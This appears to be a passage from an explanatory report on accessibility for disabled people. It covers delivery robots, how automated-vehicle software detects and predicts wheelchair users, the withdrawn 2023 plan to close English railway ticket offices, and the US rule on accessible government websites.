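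Delivery can greatly help people who cannot easily shop or carry groceries home. Starship has made this argument for its robots, according to Food Logistics' *Food Delivery Robots Pulled From College Campus After Concerns of Mobility*. To test whether the robots provide this benefit in practice, companies would have to count how many disabled customers order by robot and how many can collect the order without help.

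Tomko said she could not use Starship's robots because they were several feet below her reach. Customers usually have to come outside, open the robot's lid, lift out the food and carry it back, whereas a human courier can bring the order to the door and hand it over at a convenient height. Robots may suit people who can collect the order themselves and prefer not to deal with a stranger. In Chicago, customers can opt out of robot delivery in the ordering apps, but disabled customers would lose that option if robots replaced couriers altogether.

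Robots have produced clearer benefits through the maps they make. In four US cities, Coco's robots report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Users can mark an obstacle as cleared. The app could warn blind pedestrians of an obstacle before they reach it, but only in places that a robot has passed recently.

In the Venice neighborhood of Los Angeles, Coco found that missing curb ramps had cut off some blocks to wheelchair users and its own robots. Fortune (2026) reports curbs there as high as 14 inches. The company identified three places where new ramps would make the whole area accessible and asked the local council office for help. The office arranged with city departments to add them, which also benefited Coco. In Pittsburgh, ramps became a point of conflict because wheelchair users and robots both need them.

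Tu found no other city using robot data for accessibility repairs. Washington, D.C., requires data from Robot.com, which recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalks there and in Arlington, Virginia, last year. Cities still have to find the money for repairs once they know where the problems are.

### How software detects and predicts pedestrians

An automated car usually processes what its sensors pick up in four steps:

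1. A detector finds objects in camera images and lidar measurements and labels them, for example as pedestrians or bicycles.
2. A tracker follows each object from one moment to the next and estimates its speed and direction.
3. A prediction model forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds.
4. A planner chooses a path that avoids those places.

Detectors learn from labelled examples, so they tend to do worse on people who rarely appear in them. *When Stopping Fails* reports that training data and simulations often underrepresent disabled people. As with the software that classified wheelchairs for boarding, a high overall score can hide poor results for wheelchair users. If one in a hundred people in a test used a wheelchair, a detector that found 99 percent of the people on foot but only 80 percent of the wheelchair users would still find 98.8 percent of people overall.

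Predicting movement is harder still. A model trained mostly on people walking can learn that people move in the direction they face and shift their weight before they set off. But someone in a power wheelchair can turn on the spot and start moving without visibly changing posture, and people on crutches swing their bodies in a way that few training examples show. If the software mistakes a wheelchair for a bicycle, which a London campaigner says often happens, it may also predict that the wheelchair will move like a bicycle.

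A car can avoid a solid object without knowing what it is, so a wrong label won't necessarily cause a collision. But if the car wrongly predicts how the object will move, it has less time to brake, and at 25 mph it travels 18 feet in half a second.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, described the best-known example in a 2018 essay. She had tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections, using data on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In simulation, every model ran the friend over. The developers said that the models were immature and needed more examples of people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested them again after this extra training, they still ran her friend over, with greater confidence.

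More data made things worse because most of the added wheelchair users presumably moved forwards, which strengthened a rule that was wrong for Treviranus's friend. The story is a good warning against assuming that larger datasets will fix everything. But it is weak evidence about today's vehicles, because it concerns one person in simulations at least eight years old, and Treviranus did not name the models or give error rates.

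### Laboratory results and evidence from the road

Researchers have since built datasets to measure and improve detection. In 2017 Vasquez and colleagues published more than 17,000 labelled images of people, including users of wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, to train a hospital robot. Zhang and colleagues (2021) created X-World, a simulated city with pedestrians who use wheelchairs and canes, because ordinary driving datasets contained so few of them. *When Stopping Fails* cites another image dataset, published in 2025, for detecting mobility-aid users and classifying their aids. Detection is much easier in a hospital corridor than on a wet street at night, so a good score in the corridor does not show that a detector will work on the street.

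Even a good street dataset would not show a pedestrian's risk of being hit, because a detector may miss someone in one image and find them a fraction of a second later, when the car is still far enough away to stop. The useful figures for pedestrians would be the distance at which the whole system reliably detects people with each kind of mobility aid, and how often it then predicts their movement correctly.

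A detection test would probably have missed the causes of both incidents described above. Starship at first blamed its map, and Serve blamed its prediction of where Chaney would go. Serve's robot did detect a person and stopped in front of him.

There is little evidence from real roads because of how companies and agencies record crashes. *When Stopping Fails* notes that public and private organizations report incidents inconsistently and have no central system. The crash reports that US regulators require from automated-vehicle companies have categories for pedestrians and cyclists but none for wheelchair users, who can be identified only if the written description mentions the wheelchair. Waymo's published safety figures have also grouped all pedestrians together, so they cannot show whether disabled pedestrians face a higher risk.

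Adding a category for mobility aids to injury data would take little effort, but the numbers would accumulate slowly. If wheelchair users were 1 percent of the pedestrians a fleet injured, the fleet would injure about a hundred pedestrians for every wheelchair user in the data. Regulators could learn more quickly, and without anyone getting hurt, from track tests with dummies in wheelchairs, including one that rolls backwards.

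The results would need to be compared with those of human drivers, who also do badly. Kraemer and Benton estimated in 2015 that US wheelchair users were 36 percent more likely than the general population to die as pedestrians in traffic. An automated car could be less dangerous to wheelchair users than a human driver but still more dangerous to them than to people on foot.

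## Ticket machines in place of station staff in England

In July 2023, 13 train companies proposed to close most of England's railway ticket offices. Passengers would buy tickets from machines, websites and apps, and the clerks would move onto platforms and concourses to help people there. The plan covered 974 stations, according to *Customer Focused Stations* (2023), a statement from the companies' trade body, the Rail Delivery Group. Only the busiest stations would keep an office for the time being. The government dropped the plan in October, after two official watchdogs objected to every closure. By then disabled passengers had described in detail the help they get from clerks, much of which is unrelated to selling tickets.

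The companies promised that passengers would see more staff at stations. But Mick Lynch, then leader of the RMT rail union, told MPs that the companies had begun the redundancy process for 2,300 people, about a quarter of station jobs (Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The industry replied that it had paused the redundancies until the consultation ended.

Katie Pennick of Transport for All, a disabled-led campaign group, counted 16 East Midlands Railway stations and 78 West Midlands Railway stations where staff would have visited once a week under the proposed cuts. At Stoke, specialist help with tickets would have fallen from 14 hours a weekday to less than nine, though other staff would have stayed until the last train.

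### What clerks did that machines did not

The charity Scope asked disabled people why they found ticket machines inaccessible. Around 80 percent said they did not know which fare or ticket they needed, and would normally ask at the ticket office. About 10 percent depended on cash, 5 percent could not reach the controls, and another 5 percent could not see or read the screen. Lowering the screens would therefore not have helped most of these people. The 5 percent who could not reach the controls may still be a large share of the wheelchair users, since most disabled people do not use a wheelchair.

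British rail fares are hard to work out even for experts. Anthony Smith, then chief executive of the watchdog Transport Focus, told the Transport Committee that he would happily buy an off-peak return from a machine, but would not try to buy a ticket for a trip that went out at peak time and came back off-peak with a London travel pass. Someone with a learning disability may need help with the simpler ticket too. Machines also left out some of the cheapest options. London TravelWatch's *Ticket Office Closure Consultation Report* (2023) quotes a passenger who listed the disabled person's discount among the options that machines did not sell.

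In a survey by the sight-loss charity RNIB, 3 percent of blind and partially sighted people could use a ticket machine without problems, and 58 percent found it impossible. East Midlands Railway proposed information sessions to teach blind passengers how to use the machines, which Pennick called insulting because a lesson does not make a screen readable. Blind passengers also knew that the person behind a ticket office window was a member of staff, whereas on an open concourse they might have to hand a bank card to a stranger who claims to work there.

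Wheelchair users generally need station staff whatever ticket they hold, because many trains have a high step and someone has to bring out a ramp. Pennick, who uses a wheelchair, described arriving at a station on a Saturday afternoon after its office had closed. She had to push herself along one platform, over the footbridge and along the other to find a member of staff.

Deaf passengers often rely on an induction loop, which sends a speaker's voice straight to a hearing aid. The London Assembly (2023) warned that the ticket office is often the only designated point in a station with one. According to Pennick, one company suggested that removing the loops would improve communication because staff would be on the concourse, although it is noisier there.

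Older people were more likely to be offline. More than a fifth of people over 65 did not use the internet, according to Age UK, and the charity doubted that someone unfamiliar with computers could cope with even a well-designed machine. Many machines did not take cash. At some stations, clerks also unlocked the toilets, lifts and waiting rooms, so closing the ticket office could have closed those too.

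### The consultation and the objections

The companies first gave the public 21 days to respond, then extended the deadline to September 1. The two watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch, received about 750,000 responses between them. Of the 585,178 sent to Transport Focus, 721 supported the plan, according to its *Ticket office consultation* (2023).

Those totals count responses rather than people. Some people wrote about several stations, and campaigns by the RMT and a workers' network supplied standard texts. The watchdog's survey of 4,156 respondents is a better guide to who objected. Nearly half were over 65, and 20 percent had a long-term impairment that limited their daily activities. Disability is more common in old age, yet that figure is slightly below the disabled share of the British population, so disabled people may well have been underrepresented. Many disabled people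 had complained that they could not read the documents. Pennick asked one company for a British Sign Language version and was offered Braille.

Under the railway's ticketing agreement, a company may cut ticket office hours if the change improves the quality of service "and/or cost effectiveness" and the public can still buy tickets easily. Read literally, this would let a company save money by giving disabled passengers less help, as long as everyone could still get a ticket. Transport Focus published fuller criteria, based partly on ministers' guidance. Passengers had to receive assistance on time, get information when trains were disrupted, feel safe, and still be able to use toilets and lifts. Companies also could not penalize anyone who had been unable to buy a ticket.

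During the talks, most of the companies restored their existing staffing hours, and many agreed that staff would keep taking cash. They also proposed "Welcome Points", marked places where anyone needing help could start their journey. Transport Focus said that some of the revised proposals met most of its criteria, but it objected to all of them because a minority of stations would lose hours, nobody had tested the Welcome Points, and nothing would prevent further cuts once the offices had closed. London TravelWatch also objected on cost, because the industry would not show it the figures, which the trade body said were commercially confidential.

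Two disabled passengers had meanwhile gone to court: Sarah Leadbetter, who is registered blind, and Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user with hearing loss. They argued that the consultation was unfair because it gave too little information about how disabled people would be affected and its documents were hard to access, according to *Disabled rail users seek judicial review of consultation by rail operators* (2023), a statement from their solicitors, Leigh Day. On October 31, the government asked the companies to withdraw the plan. LBC's *Legal challenge over rail ticket office closures dropped after Government U-turn* (2023) reports that Leadbetter and Paulley ended their claim in December.

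Ministers may have been retreating from their own idea. The trade body told MPs that the proposals came from the industry, but Modern Railways wrote in *Major stations could lose facilities in cull* that it understood the Treasury and the transport department had firmly driven them.

### The industry's figures

The companies' main argument was that few people still used ticket offices. The Rail Delivery Group's launch statement, *Proposals to update the railway for how passengers use it today*, compares their use in the mid-1990s and in 2022. Executives gave the other figures below to the Transport Committee.

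| | Share bought at a ticket office |
|---|---|
| All tickets, mid-1990s | 82% |
| All tickets, 2022 | 12% |
| All tickets, 2023 to September | About 7% |
| Journeys with Chiltern Railways, 2023 | About 18% |
| Tickets for holders of a Disabled Persons Railcard | About 20% |

Disabled railcard holders used ticket offices at between 1.7 and three times the average rate, depending on which year's average is used. But more than half of their tickets were digital. Simon Moorhead of the Rail Delivery Group reasonably argued that buying in advance spares some disabled people an anxious wait in a queue.

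The industry also said that passengers could have made 99 percent of ticket office transactions at a machine or online. That figure would include an ordinary single to London that a blind passenger bought from a clerk, even if that passenger could not have used the machine. When MPs asked who still bought tickets at the offices, the companies had no breakdown, according to Business Traveller's *Transport committee says proposed rail ticket office closures going too far* (2023). The companies also did not count people who came to the window with a question and bought nothing.

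Cost was a serious concern, because the railway was receiving £10 million a day in subsidy. Lynch put the intended saving at £95 million. If that was an annual figure, it would have covered nine or ten days of that year's subsidy.

The claim that closing ticket offices frees staff depends on how many staff stay. Suppose a station has four people on duty, one of them selling tickets. If the office closes and all four remain, the number out on the station rises from three to four. If the company also cuts one job, the number stays at three, and those three have to help people with the machines as well.

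### When the change could have improved access

Some disabled passengers would have gained from the plan if it had been well staffed. A clerk with a queue at the window cannot easily leave to put out a ramp, so someone who buys tickets by phone but needs help boarding might have waited less with staff already outside the office. Transport Focus supported in principle moving staff out of the offices, if the companies did it well.

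Chiltern Railways already had a good model at Oxford Parkway and Bicester. According to Pennick, each station had a large information desk with a hearing loop, usually staffed by two people. They took cash, sold every kind of ticket, and could assist passengers and book a taxi if the lift was broken. She saw no practical difference from a ticket office except that the desk had no glass.

However, the ticketing agreement legally protects the hours of ticket offices but not of information desks, so a company could later remove the staff without a public consultation. Richard Allan, Chiltern's managing director, would not agree to a rule fixing the number of staff hours, and wanted to be free to match staffing to the timetable. The industry suggested relying on accessible travel policies, which the rail regulator approves and enforces. London TravelWatch thought these policies were weaker, because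 the watchdogs would only be consulted and could no longer formally object.

Simple fares and minimum staffing might also be needed before ticket offices close. London Underground closed many of its offices in 2015, but Lynch, who opposed that change too, pointed out that its fares are simple and that fire regulations set minimum staffing at stations below ground. The national railway companies wanted to close their offices before the government had simplified fares and without any such minimum.

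A better machine could have met part of the need. The industry was testing machines with a video link to a clerk elsewhere, who could explain fares to passengers who did not know what to buy, a problem for many people in Scope's survey. A clear picture of the clerk might also help some people with hearing loss. But a clerk on a screen, like a robotaxi company's remote staff, cannot bring a ramp. Existing remote help was also unreliable. According to Pennick, only 51 percent of the regulator's test passengers managed to get help from a help point, which connects passengers to an operator by voice.

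The plan would therefore probably have improved access at stations that kept all their staff, gave them a fixed desk with a hearing loop, and sold every type of ticket at that desk for cash or card. The upgraded machines also needed to come first, and the staffing needed legal protection. Few of the original proposals came close to meeting these conditions.

### Stations in 2025 and 2026

The Welcome Points remained after the plan that produced them was dropped. After a trial at 37 stations, the industry is installing them across the network, according to Good News For The UK's *New 'Welcome Points' rolled out at railway stations to improve passenger accessibility* (2026). One passenger said they had let her travel by train for the first time in 15 years. Because the ticket offices stayed open, a Welcome Point can now add to the help at a station instead of making up for a closed ticket office,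 but someone still has to answer it.

Ticket machines remain a problem for blind and partially sighted people. RNIB's *Half of blind and partially sighted people fear being left stranded* describes a survey of 1,197 people in February 2025. SW Londoner reports that 71 percent of them called the machines difficult or impossible to use. When buying tickets, 42 percent preferred a person at a ticket office, twice as many as chose a smartphone app. In the charity's earlier survey, 76 percent preferred the ticket office, but the two surveys may have offered different choices, so the fall does not necessarily mean that people now like the alternatives more.

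Keeping the staff has not made their help dependable. Only 44 percent of those surveyed said assistance staff reliably met them. In 2026 the regulator found that Northern, one of the largest operators, had not delivered the disability training that its accessible travel policy required. Northern has since completed a 23-point plan to fix this, according to Disabled World's *Northern Improves Disability Training After ORR Review* (2026). The case suggests that the regulator can enforce these policies, but only after passengers have met untrained staff.

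A government can also reduce the service without closing any offices. Eslamdoust (2025), in *Saving ScotRail*, writes that Scotland decided in autumn 2024 to cut opening hours at 101 stations by up to 98 hours a week, or 14 hours a day. Eslamdoust leads a rail union that opposes the cuts, and objects that ministers relied on a consultation from 2022.

### The US rule on government websites and apps

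If people have to buy tickets online, they need a website they can use. In April 2024 the US Justice Department issued a rule that requires the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments, including public transit agencies, to meet Level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, images need descriptions that a screen reader can speak, and people who cannot use a mouse must be able to do everything from a keyboard.

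Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until April 2026 to comply, but that month the department postponed the deadline to April 26, 2027. Smaller governments have until April 26, 2028, as do special districts of any size, which include many transit authorities.

The rule exempts archived pages, many older documents, and most material that the public posts. It applies when a city hires a company to run its booking app. It does not cover a robotaxi company's own app, although the Americans with Disabilities Act still bars the company from discriminating. The rule sets no height for a ticket machine's screen and does not require a cash slot, a telephone line or a member of staff.

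Scope's figures give a rough idea of how much such a rule would have helped in England. It would most directly help the 5 percent who could not see or read the screen. Clearer labels might also help some of the 80 percent who did not know which ticket to buy, but many of them would still want to ask someone, just as some passengers in Grand Rapids kept booking the shuttle by phone.
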